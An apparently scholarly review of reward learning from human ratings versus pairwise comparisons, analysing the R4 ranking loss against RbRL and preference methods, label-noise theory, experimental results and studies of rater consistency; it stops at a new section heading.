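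Soft ranks stop changing once returns are more than one point apart. When the classes are in the right order and well separated, the loss is zero and training no longer changes the returns. Clips with the same rating can then keep different returns, whereas RbRL would continue to push the returns of all "good" clips towards the top of the range.

The ranks also stop changing when two clips are far apart in the *wrong* order. Suppose there are two classes and a clip labelled "bad" has a return ten points above one labelled "good". The Bradley-Terry loss would have almost its maximum gradient on this pair, but R4's gradient is zero. This protects the reward model from isolated mislabelled clips, but it also prevents R4 from directly correcting a serious error of its own, since a clip's return only changes when another clip in its set has a similar return. This is less of a problem because each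 update uses 64 sets of clips, so some returns are likely to be close, and because a penalty on large rewards discourages the returns from spreading out.

### Counting misordered pairs

With exact ranks, the loss has a simpler form. The following is a derivation from the formula above, not a result from the paper. For any set with one clip per class,

$$L_{\text{rMSE}}=\frac2n\sum_{\text{misordered pairs}}|c_i-c_j|.$$

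In the example, the only misordered pair has ratings of 1 and 0, which again gives $\frac23\times1$. The penalty for placing a "good" clip below a "bad" one is twice the penalty for swapping clips from neighbouring classes.

R4 therefore learns from comparisons, using the ratings to form the pairs. If 100 ratings are spread evenly over four classes, they order 3,750 pairs of clips. R4 differs from the Bradley-Terry loss mainly in giving more weight to pairs whose ratings are further apart and in limiting how much a single pair can add to the loss.

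Each set contains one clip per class, so every class appears equally often in training, however few clips it has, which corrects for class imbalance automatically. But if a class has only one clip, that clip is in every set, and if the rater misrated it by accident, the error affects every update.

The choice of scale still influences the loss. Suppose a rater who uses "bad", "ok" and "good" splits "bad" into five grades. The worst clips are now six classes below "good" instead of two, while "ok" is still one class below. Training then gives relatively more weight to separating the worst behaviour from everything else, and less to telling "ok" from "good".

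Like RbRL and pairwise preferences, R4 ignores the absolute level of the reward. If a rater calls every clip "bad", there is only one class and nothing to rank.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues emphasise that R4 comes with a formal guarantee. It rests on these assumptions:

- The rater has a fixed reward in mind and assigns ratings by cutting its returns into bins, without mistakes.
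- The reward model is able to represent that reward.
- The ranking operator gives exact ranks.

Under these assumptions, the reward functions that minimize the loss are exactly those that place every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. If a reward orders the clips correctly, every rank equals its rating and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every possible set, every pair of clips with different ratings must be in the right order, since each such pair appears together in some set. Kharyal and colleagues call this set of solutions *complete*, because it includes every reward that fits the ratings, and *minimal*, because it includes no others.

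The theorem doesn't show that squared errors on ranks are better than other ranking losses, because a plain count of the misordered pairs has exactly the same solutions. It also allows any reward that keeps the order of the classes, whatever the distances between them and whatever the order within each class. In the example with 100 ratings, 1,200 pairs of clips have the same rating, so the theorem doesn't restrict their order.

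More importantly, the theorem only covers the rated clips. If none of them shows the walker diving forward, a reward model can give diving the highest reward and still have a loss of zero. The policy then trains on that reward and may well learn to dive. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient-based training will find a solution. Training may fail to find one because the gradient vanishes for badly misordered clips.

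A second theorem replaces exact ranks with ranks that are off by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2},$$

which is 0.41 for four classes and 0.37 for six. But no smooth operator can be this accurate for all returns. As one clip overtakes another, their exact ranks swap, so a smooth operator has to pass through a point where it is off by at least a half. The actual soft ranks therefore exclude some correct rewards whose returns are too close together. This is mostly harmless, since multiplying such a reward by a large enough number separates the returns without changing which policy is best.

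### Whether RbRL can exclude the true reward

Kharyal and colleagues also set out to prove that the rater's true reward always has the lowest possible loss in R4, but not always in RbRL. The claim about R4 follows from Theorem 1.

Their argument about RbRL relies on White and colleagues' claim that a label is most probable at the midpoint of its class, which is false for the lowest and highest classes. They conclude that RbRL would prefer another reward over a true reward that puts every clip slightly above the midpoint of its class, but no reward can do this in RbRL, because rescaling always moves the lowest return to 0, which is below the midpoint of the lowest class.

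Their conclusion is still correct, as a simpler example shows. Suppose the true normalized returns of four clips are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the rater calls the first two "bad" and the others "good". With a boundary at 0.5 and $k=30$, the average RbRL loss of the true reward is 0.024. A reward model that gives both "bad" clips a return of 0 and both "good" clips a return of 1 has a loss of 0.0000003. RbRL's loss therefore favours the second reward, although it erases real differences between clips. In R4, both rewards have a loss of zero with exact ranks.

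This makes the problem more common than the original argument implies, since good clips usually differ from one another. Its practical importance is less certain, because a loss of 0.024 is already small and a reward model may be unable to give the same return to visibly different clips. R4 doesn't push the reward model away from the true reward, but it can't identify the true reward either.

### Wrong labels with two classes

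The theorems assume perfect ratings. With two classes and exact ranks, it is possible to work out what wrong labels do. The loss for a set is 0 if the "good" clip ranks above the "bad" one and 1 otherwise. Averaged over all possible sets, it is

$$L_{\text{rMSE}}=1-\text{AUC},$$

where the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random "good" clip has a higher return than a random "bad" one.

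Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out how wrong labels affect this quantity. Let $\alpha$ be the share of clips labelled "good" that are really bad, and $\beta$ the share of clips labelled "bad" that are really good. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{noisy}}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

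As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, the reward model with the highest AUC on the noisy labels also has the highest AUC on the correct labels, so it can be identified without knowing the error rates.

But noise makes the best reward model harder to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are truly good, and the rater mislabels 20% of the clips in each class. The rater then labels 260 clips "good", of which 180 are actually bad. This gives $\alpha=0.69$ and $\beta=0.03$, so a perfect reward model has an AUC of 0.64 on the noisy labels, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Differences in AUC between reward models are 28% as large as they would be with correct labels. With a thousand ratings, the better model may still score clearly higher, but with a hundred it could easily score lower by chance. If half the clips were good, the differences would be 60% as large at the same error rate.

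The formula assumes that all clips in a class are equally likely to be mislabeled. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the analysis to error rates that vary from one example to the next. Its proof covers only errors that preserve the order of the examples, so that an example more likely to be truly positive is also more likely to get a positive label. A rater who consistently mistakes flailing for progress would violate that condition.

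Soft ranks complicate the result too. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses a version of the formula for smooth losses, but the losses have to be symmetric, meaning that the losses for a correct order and its reverse add up to a constant. In R4, they add up to 1 when two returns are at least a point apart, but to only 0.5 when the returns are equal. The exact result therefore doesn't carry over to clips with similar returns. A single pair still ends up in the right order if its labels are right more often than wrong. If the labels are reversed with probability $p$, the gap with the lowest expected loss is $1-2p$. For example, labels that are wrong 30% of the time shrink the gap from 1 to 0.4.

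### More classes, and the effect of sampling

Kharyal and colleagues' own noise analysis covers any number of classes. They consider one clip and average its loss over the ratings it might receive. If $\mu$ is the clip's average rating, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{rank}-c)^2\big]=(\text{rank}-\mu)^2+\text{Var}(c).$$

The variance doesn't depend on the reward model, so the expected loss is lowest when the rank equals the average rating. They conclude that R4 learns the correct order as long as clips from better classes get higher ratings on average. For example, if a rater calls 30% of bad clips "ok" and 30% of good clips "ok", the average ratings are 0.3 for bad clips and 1.7 for good ones, so good clips still rank higher.

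Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores how R4 chooses its clips. They treat the clip as fixed and let its label vary, whereas R4 draws clips according to the label they received. If "good" is a rare label, a bad clip mislabeled "good" appears in training far more often than a bad clip labeled correctly.

The formula for misordered pairs can take this into account. With exact ranks and unlimited data, the order with the lowest loss sorts clips by a *reweighted* average rating,

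$$m(\sigma)=\frac{\sum_i i\,P(i\mid\sigma)/P(i)}{\sum_i P(i\mid\sigma)/P(i)},$$

where $P(i\mid\sigma)$ is the probability that the clip gets label $i$, and $P(i)$ is the share of all clips with that label. If all labels are equally common, this is the ordinary average. Otherwise, rare labels count for more, and the order can change.

Suppose a rater sees 1,000 clips, most of them bad. The rater gives a random wrong label to one in five bad clips and harshly calls half the ok clips "bad".

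| True class | Clips | Labelled "bad" | Labelled "ok" | Labelled "good" | Average rating | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 900 | 720 | 90 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Ok | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Good | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The average ratings are in the correct order, so Kharyal and colleagues' analysis predicts that R4 will learn that order. But the reweighted averages put bad clips above ok ones, because 90 of the 110 clips labelled "good" are really bad and R4 includes one of these 110 clips in every set.

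Drawing pairs at random from all the clips and weighting each pair by its difference in ratings would restore the ordinary average. But the few good clips would then have little influence, so R4's protection against imbalance would be lost. The example is constructed, and the problem disappears when the labels are equally common, as they were in the offline simulations before noise was added. Human participants used their labels much less evenly.

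### Offline experiments

The offline experiments isolate the effect of the loss, because R4 and RbRL learned from the same clips with the same training procedure. Kharyal and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the environment reward, stored its behaviour during training, and divided the returns into four or six rating classes. The tasks were Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target, Inverted Double Pendulum, where a cart balances two linked poles, and Cheetah. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation of the final return over five runs. Returns on Reacher are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Learning speed is the area under the learning curve.

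| Task | R4 | RbRL | p-value, final return | p-value, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 ± 3.5 | −39.1 ± 13.0 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Double Pendulum | 9,212 ± 273 | 8,486 ± 1,240 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Cheetah | 3,638 ± 1,116 | 1,746 ± 1,380 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 either learned faster or reached higher returns on every task, with p-values below 0.03, but their results for Reacher don't meet that threshold. Accepting success on either measure also makes a false positive more likely. Still, R4 had the better average on both measures in all three tasks, and its advantage on Reacher and Cheetah is large. This is decent evidence that the ranking loss works better than RbRL's on these tasks, though the size of the advantage is uncertain after five runs.

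They then tested wrong labels on Double Pendulum, where the two methods had ended with similar returns. They moved a share of the ratings one class up or down, with equal probability. R4 got worse as this share increased, but with 80% of the ratings moved, it did about as well as RbRL did with 10% moved.

The difference is large, but this kind of noise suits R4 very well. If a rating is equally likely to move up or down, its average stays the same, so the average ratings stay in the correct order even if every rating moves. Ratings at the ends of the scale may be an exception, but the order still holds there. The test covered only one task and didn't include harsh raters, errors that depend on what the clip shows, or random slips across the whole scale.

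A similar test on Reacher varied the number of rating classes. R4's performance stayed about the same, while RbRL's depended heavily on the number.

### Online experiments

In the online experiments, a simulated teacher rated or compared 50-step clips while a SAC agent learned. The experiments compared R4 with RbRL and three preference methods: PEBBLE, SURF, which adds data augmentation, and QPA, whose queries are about the agent's recent behaviour. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final return over five runs of each method on each task. The maximum return is 1,000.

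| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 ± 173 | 77 ± 60 | 246 ± 214 | 367 ± 205 | 627 ± 199 |
| Walker, stand | 594 ± 224 | 239 ± 133 | 154 ± 31 | 293 ± 114 | 215 ± 101 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 ± 61 | 111 ± 210 | 464 ± 187 | 496 ± 106 | 502 ± 113 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 ± 198 | 438 ± 339 | 107 ± 185 | 142 ± 194 | 59 ± 138 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 ± 86 | 467 ± 27 | 215 ± 234 | 120 ± 178 | 63 ± 120 |
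| Humanoid, stand | 537 ± 157 | 5 ± 3 | 30 ± 32 | 5 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 |

R4 had the highest average on five of the six tasks. Its advantage was clearest on Humanoid, where every other method failed. On the two Quadruped tasks, R4 and RbRL did about equally well, and both did much better than the preference methods.

The reported significance tests overstate the certainty of these results. For final returns, the p-values match the means and standard deviations only if each method had about 50 observations. Since there were five runs, the tests probably treat ten measurements from each run as independent. For walking, the paper gives a p-value of 0.005 for R4 against QPA, but with five observations each, the same means and standard deviations would give about 0.4.

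The tests of learning speed use one data point per run. Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 learned significantly faster than all four baselines on three tasks, using a threshold of 0.0125 to allow for the four comparisons. In their tables, R4 meets this threshold against all four baselines only on Humanoid.

R4 had advantages besides its loss. It collected more feedback early in training and less later, and it drew a third of its clips from the top 30% of recent behaviour by predicted return. R4 did about as well without these additions on two of the three tasks where Kharyal and colleagues tested this. The baselines did no better, and sometimes worse, with the same additions, so they probably account for only a small part of R4's lead.

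The simulated rating scale may matter more. On the walking task, the teacher started with 16 rating classes and later merged some, leaving 10. For standing, the early boundaries included 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, on the scale of a full episode's return. Someone who knows what returns an untrained walker gets can choose boundaries that separate its early attempts, but no human rater could see such small differences. A perfect rating with 16 classes can carry up to 4 bits, while a comparison can carry at most 1. The baselines kept their default settings, so RbRL probably didn't benefit from these custom scales either.

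Kharyal and colleagues counted a comparison of two clips as one query, the same as a rating of one clip. This favours the preference methods, because a comparison takes people longer, but it doesn't make up for the extra information in a perfect 16-class rating. The small number of queries also seems to have affected the results. PEBBLE scored 246 on the walking task in their experiments, but 877 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with a perfect teacher.

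### The user study

Eight people took part in the user study. Seven rated clips of Reacher, and six rated clips of Hopper hopping forward. They saw 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and the researchers drew 100 ratings at random from each set. Both methods learned from the same ratings, with five reward models and five policies per participant.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | p-value, final return |
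|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned significantly faster on both tasks. This is the best evidence for R4, because the ratings came from people and the differences are large compared with the variation between participants.

The design gave R4 an important advantage by letting participants choose their own scales, which had 4 to 12 classes, and add a class below the lowest one when they saw a worse clip. R4 handles such scales easily, while RbRL does poorly when the number of classes doesn't suit it, as the simulated test on Reacher showed. Some participants also put only one clip in a class. R4 balances the classes automatically, but Luu and colleagues have shown that RbRL can use balanced batches too. A fairer test would have included a fixed scale with three to five classes and a version of RbRL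 with balanced batches.

Practitioners may still prefer a free scale, and then R4's flexibility is an advantage. But the study can't show how much of the improvement came from ranking and how much from balancing the classes.

The ratings were probably also less noisy than uninstructed raters would have given. For Hopper, the instructions ranked an immediate fall lowest, followed by a brief attempt to stand, a single hop, and several hops in a row, which is close to a ready-made four-class scale. Participants could replay clips, and the researchers encouraged them to skip any they were unsure about.

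In Hopper, clip length was another hint. Clips ended early if the robot fell, so longer ones usually showed better behaviour. A reward model that gave the same positive reward at every step would already rank many of the clips correctly.

Participants found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, though the first three didn't fill in this questionnaire. Nobody tried comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether ratings are easier.

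Kharyal and colleagues have released the clips, raw ratings and environment returns as a dataset. They warn against comparing different people's ratings because each person uses a different scale. The average number of classes is 6.22 for Reacher and 6.57 for Hopper. These averages aren't possible with seven people for Reacher and six for Hopper, so the dataset may include additional raters. The dataset could be used to test how well R4 handles real imbalance, or whether several people's rankings can train one reward model.

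The Reacher clips that people rated had an average environment return of −13.3, and the worst had −45.0. Policies trained with R4 averaged −27.7, which is worse than the average clip, and those trained with RbRL were close to the worst clip. The policies probably did poorly because 100 ratings were too few, or because the reward model was wrong about behaviour that the clips didn't show. Human disagreement with the environment reward is unlikely to be the main cause, because R4 did only slightly better with simulated ratings.

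## Scoring against comparing when raters are noisy

R4 uses ratings only to rank clips, and people could also rank them directly by comparing them. Whether ratings or comparisons are more useful depends on how noisy each is. The clearest theory on this comes from crowdsourcing, and some of the most careful measurements of raters come from translation, so both need some adjustment before they apply to robot clips.

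### Two models of noise

Shah and colleagues assume that every item has a true quality $q_j$. A score is that quality plus a random error, and a comparison reports which of two items seems better after a random error has shifted the difference between them:

$$\text{score}=q_j+\varepsilon_s,\qquad \text{comparison}=\text{sign}(q_j-q_k+\varepsilon_c).$$

Both errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\tau_s$ for scores and $\tau_c$ for comparisons. The comparison formula is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley-Terry.

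Suppose people give $N$ answers about $d$ items, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. Each item then gets $N/d$ scores, and their average has an expected squared error of $d\tau_s^2/N$. For comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible method has a worst-case squared error per item between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\tau_c^2}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\tau_c^2}{N},\qquad \kappa=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\tau_c}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\tau_c}\right)\right),$$

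where all qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The errors of both formats depend on $d$ and $N$ in the same way, so collecting more answers never changes which format is better. Only the two noise levels and the range of qualities matter. Comparing is certain to win if $(\tau_s/\tau_c)^2$ is above $5/\kappa^2$, and scoring is certain to win if it is below $0.0008\kappa$.

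These limits are too far apart to be useful in practice. With $B=1$ and $\tau_c=1$, comparing is certain to be better only if $\tau_s$ is above about 100, and scoring only if $\tau_s$ is below about 0.004, although the best and worst items differ by just 2. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) reach the same kind of condition in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* and leave the exact boundary to future work.

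A standard large-sample calculation shows how noisy comparisons can be before scoring becomes more accurate. The calculation is derived from the two models and is not a result from either paper. When two items are almost equally good, a comparison carries $2/\pi$, or 64%, as much information about their difference as a numerical measurement of it with the same noise. If all the items are of similar quality, the error per item is therefore about $\frac{\pi}{4}\,d\tau_c^2/N$, and comparing gives a smaller error than scoring if $\tau_c$ is less than 1.13 times $\tau_s$.

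For example, with 100 clips, 10,000 answers and a noise level of 1 for both formats, scores estimate each clip's quality with a typical error of 0.10. Comparisons have a typical error of 0.09 if the clips are all about equally good, 0.10 if their qualities are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and 0.14 if they are spread evenly from −3 to 3. Comparisons get worse as the range widens because more pairs have an obvious winner. A pair that differs by 3 carries only 1/44 as much information as a pair of equally good clips.

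Ratings are also coarser than the exact scores in this model. A two-class rating works like a comparison between the clip and a fixed boundary, so it too carries at most 64% of the information in a score. For clips of similar quality near the class boundary, the table shows the largest $\tau_c/\tau_s$ at which comparing is still the better choice.

| What is held equal | Against exact scores | Against two-class ratings |
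|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| Time, at the speeds in White and colleagues' user study | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Number of clips watched | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If people compared two clips by scoring each and picking the higher score, the errors in both scores would affect the comparison, and $\tau_c$ would be $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) times $\tau_s$. Comparing would then do worse than scoring in five of the six cases and equally well in the other. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people comparing clips more accurately than this method would allow.

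### Whether people compare more accurately than they score

Direct comparisons are usually less noisy than scores. In their crowdsourcing experiments, Shah and colleagues turned scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher, counting a tie as half an error. They then compared the error rate with that of direct comparisons. The table uses the error rates from the 2015 paper. The last column is a rough estimate of $\tau_c/\tau_s$, assuming all the pairs in a task are equally difficult.

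| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Implied noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 0.87 |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 0.93 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 1.13 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 1.20 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 1.25 |

Every ratio is below 1.41, so people apparently don't compare items by scoring each one separately. With equal numbers of answers, comparing would clearly beat exact scores only for the circles and the notes, but it would beat two-class ratings on all five tasks. Rating clips is probably closer to judging circles than to guessing distances, because a rater can see the difference between two clips and needs no outside knowledge. But circles differ in only one way, while one clip may show a faster gait and another a more stable one.

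Two more tasks had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues measured how often workers disagreed with each other. Workers disagreed on 31% of comparisons and 35% of scores when judging search results. For advertising taglines, the task that depended most on taste, they disagreed on 44% of comparisons and 42% of scores, so comparing did not reduce disagreement.

The researchers also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers, repeating this 100 times for three tasks. Comparisons had a clearly lower squared error than scores for the distances (0.17 against 0.33), a slightly lower error for the notes (0.44 against 0.51), and about the same error for spelling (0.36 against 0.35). Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks, and the order matters most for a reward model.

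However, the result for distances is doubtful. The 2014 paper gave an error rate of 46% for scored distances, and the 2015 paper changed it to 20% but kept the combined estimates. Those estimates have a rank correlation of 0.085 with the true distances, so about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order. Combining five people's scores should not raise the error rate from an individual rate of 20% to 46%, so the combined estimates may still contain whatever problem the 2015 paper corrected in the error rates.

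### Personal rating scales

So far, we have assumed that rating errors are independent. In practice, one rater may be lenient on every clip. This does no harm when we compare that rater's own scores, but it can distort comparisons between clips scored by different raters.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, study an extreme version of this problem. Two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scale can have any shape, as long as better items get higher scores. One reviewer might score only from 0.6 to 1, while the other never goes above 0.4.

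Choosing the item with the higher score is right only half the time here, because the lenient reviewer always gives the higher score and the rule picks whichever item that reviewer happened to get. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss for every pair of scales. Comparing the two items' mean or median scores has no such guarantee either, however many reviewers there are.

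A rule that includes some chance does have one. It picks the higher-scored item with probability

$$\frac{1+g(|y_1-y_2|)}{2},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $g$ is any function that rises from 0 towards 1, such as $g(x)=x/(1+x)$. Suppose the items have true qualities of 0.3 and 0.8, and that one reviewer reports the true quality while the other adds 1 to it. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks correctly with a probability of 80%. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8, and the rule is right only 33% of the time. Since both assignments are equally likely, it is right 57% of the time overall.

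The rule works because the gap is larger when the generous reviewer has the better item. Scores from unknown scales therefore contain some information beyond each reviewer's ranking, contrary to what many researchers had believed. Wang and Shah extend the result to reviewers who each score two of many items. If all true rankings are equally likely, a method that uses the gaps to order items the reviewers' rankings leave unordered beats every method that uses only the rankings.

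The gain is small, though. In Wang and Shah's simulation with one biased reviewer, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss, which lowers the error rate from 50% to about 45%. If both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, trusting the higher score would always be right, while the rule would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, because people who spend very little time on each answer may give scores that contradict their own rankings. Rating a two-second clip in about four seconds is such a task. The result therefore shows that ratings from different people can be useful when pooled, but it doesn't offer a good method for pooling them.

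A more common remedy is to standardize each person's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, but this has had mixed results. Wang and Shah report that John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, found that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". One likely reason is that a conference reviewer scores only a few papers, so their average depends as much on the papers as on the reviewer. An average over hundreds of clips is a much more reliable measure of the rater.

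Standardizing each rater's scores could still go wrong in an online loop. If one person rates the walker's first clips and another rates its last, the second person's average should be higher because the walker has improved. Subtracting each person's average would remove that improvement from the data. Giving the raters some clips in common would be safer, as would using each person's labels only to order the clips that person saw. R4 could do the latter by drawing each set of clips from a single rater, and RbRL could fit separate class boundaries for each rater.

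### How consistent people are when rating translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured the consistency of both scores and comparisons. Sixteen university students rated 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers repeated 200 translations for the first group and 100 pairs for the second to see whether people would give the same answer again.

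The study reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Agreement between people | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardized per person | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

People repeated their own comparisons somewhat more reliably than their ratings, but individuals varied a lot and the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.16$). Agreement between people was almost the same for the two formats until Kreutzer and colleagues standardized the ratings, which significantly increased agreement on them. Standardizing removes differences in leniency, so it can't be applied to comparisons, which don't contain them. In either format, someone who cares mostly about grammar will still disagree with someone who cares mostly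 about meaning.

Leaving out inconsistent raters helped more. Agreement rose to 0.51 among the eight most self-consistent people who gave ratings, and to 0.39 among the five most self-consistent people who made comparisons. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Repeating some of the clips is an easy way to test consistency and would work for robots too, but consistent raters don't necessarily have good judgement.

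The participants found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them (5.7 against 4.8, on a scale where 10 meant very easy). The hardest part of rating was weighing different kinds of error against each other. Comparing was difficult when the translations were similar or similarly bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of answer. The one trained on standardized ratings with a squared-error loss agreed better with a measure of translation quality than the Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons. Training the translation system with the ratings-based reward improved it by more than one point of BLEU, a common measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. This is good evidence that a few hundred imperfect ratings can be useful. But in an earlier project on an e-commerce site, 148,000 star ratings from users had failed to improve translations.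 The researchers blamed the ratings' unreliability, so the raters' care seems to have mattered more than the number of ratings.

These results may not apply to clips. Both translations in a pair had the same German source, so a comparison held the sentence's difficulty constant, while a rating mixed it with the translation's quality. Comparing two clips of a walker holds difficulty constant only if they start from similar positions. Kreutzer and colleagues also chose pairs whose quality differed a lot by an automatic measure, which should make comparing easier. Preference methods such as PEBBLE do roughly the opposite and choose pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. Raters can also reread a sentence, but they may see a stumble only once.

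However, repeatability may not be very different for clips. If Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers used "good" and "bad" equally often, repeating 76.3% of their labels would correspond to an alpha of about 0.53. This is close to the alpha for comparisons of translations and above the alpha for ratings.

Neither Kreutzer and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues gave both formats to the same people, so their studies can't show how often someone who rates one item above another would also prefer it in a direct comparison. That matters for R4, which assumes that when a rater gives two clips different ratings, he would choose the higher-rated one. A rater could give the same answers every time within each format and still contradict himself between them, for example by rating clips on speed but noticing posture when he sees them side by side.

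### Simulated ratings and comparisons on control tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten tasks: six with robots that walk, run or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with driving. They collected segments of up to 50 steps from agents at many stages of training and used 10,000 pieces of feedback of each kind.

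- *Ratings* ran from 1 to 10, with bins of equal width over the range of returns.
- *Comparisons* favoured the segment with the higher return. The researchers left out pairs whose returns differed by less than 10% of a standard deviation.
- *Demonstrations* came from expert agents. The reward model learned to prefer them to random behaviour.
- *Corrections* paired a segment with an expert's better attempt from the same starting state.
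- *Descriptions* gave the average reward for a group of similar states and actions.
- *Descriptive preferences* compared two such groups.

The reward model minimised a squared error for ratings and descriptions, and the Bradley-Terry loss for the other four types. A policy was then trained on each reward model, with five runs per setting.

Metz and colleagues report that, when feedback was error-free, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did best on Swimmer. On three tasks, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the expert's, but on Swimmer and Ant the results were far below those from the environment reward. The paper plots the returns but doesn't list them, so it is hard to judge how much the results from ratings and comparisons differed.

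Descriptions probably succeed because they provide so much help, giving a reward for a single moment instead of a total for 50 steps. People would find it hard to assign numbers to 10,000 groups of joint angles and torques, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect.

Ratings did much better in Metz and colleagues' study than exact returns did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, although both used a squared-error loss. Christiano and colleagues blamed their poor result on widely varying returns, which a scale from 1 to 10 avoids. Metz and colleagues also had 10,000 labels instead of 700. One person would need about 12 hours to give that many ratings at the speed of White and colleagues' participants. The study therefore shows that ratings can work when they are plentiful, but it provides less evidence about small labeling budgets.

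The choice of reward network also affected the gap between the two formats. In a preliminary test on Cheetah, with four runs and feedback on single steps, averaging several reward networks raised the agent trained on comparisons to the level of one trained on the environment reward. Averaging made the agent trained on ratings worse.

To simulate mistakes, Metz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each rating, cut off at the ends of the scale. For comparisons, they added noise to the segments' returns and recomputed which was higher, so the preference flipped more often when the returns were close. With three runs per setting, more noise generally made the learned reward less like the environment reward, and this effect was larger for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions, but the policies were often surprisingly robust to the noise.

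Part of the reason may be that this noise mostly preserves the average order of the ratings. At a noise level of 0.5, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 5 points before the cut-off. A segment that deserves a 10 then gets about 6.5 on average, and one that deserves a 1 gets about 4.5. The gap shrinks from nine points to two, but with thousands of ratings the reward model can still learn which segments are better. In the PPO experiments, the researchers also rescaled the rewards, which should undo much of the shrinkage.

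However, this noise doesn't test the two formats fairly. The simulation adds separate errors to two returns and picks the higher one, which is how people would compare clips if they scored each one in their heads. It therefore leaves out the extra accuracy that Shah and colleagues found in direct comparisons. But it also leaves out careless mistakes on obvious pairs, which do the most harm to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry loss, and it gives every rating the same scale. Metz and colleagues say that their method may underestimate human errors such as misclicks, and recommend fitting the noise to measurements of real people.

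### Where each format is strongest

Comparisons help most when several people judge clips of similar quality, because the raters' leniency and slow drift largely cancel and few of the answers are obvious in advance. This is the situation late in training, when most of the walker's clips are decent.

Ratings are most useful when one person with a steady standard judges clips of very different quality. Ratings share a common scale, whereas the value of a comparison depends on which clips are paired. Shah and colleagues (2015) analyse how the choice of pairs affects the error when people make $N$ comparisons among $d$ items. If people compare every pair, the squared error per item grows in proportion to $d/N$. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error grows at least as fast as $d^2/N$, because small errors add up along the chain. The error is similarly large when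 a single comparison links two separate groups. In an experiment with 140 crowdworkers, comparing every pair generally gave the best results and the chain gave the worst.

When an online preference method mostly compares recent clips with each other, its comparisons form something close to such a chain. The clips from each stage of training are well connected, but few comparisons link early clips to late ones. The theory treats every item as unrelated to the rest, whereas a reward model can generalise between clips from different stages that show similar movements, so the problem should be milder in practice. Ratings avoid the problem altogether if the rater's standard stays fixed.

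In the theory, comparing every clip with one reference clip is also within a constant factor of the best design. Raters would see a fixed standard and have only one new clip to watch each time. The reference would need replacing as the robot improves, because comparing a good gait with an early fall reveals almost nothing. Having raters compare the old and new references several times would keep the two sets of answers on the same scale.

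## How errors in the learned reward affect the policy

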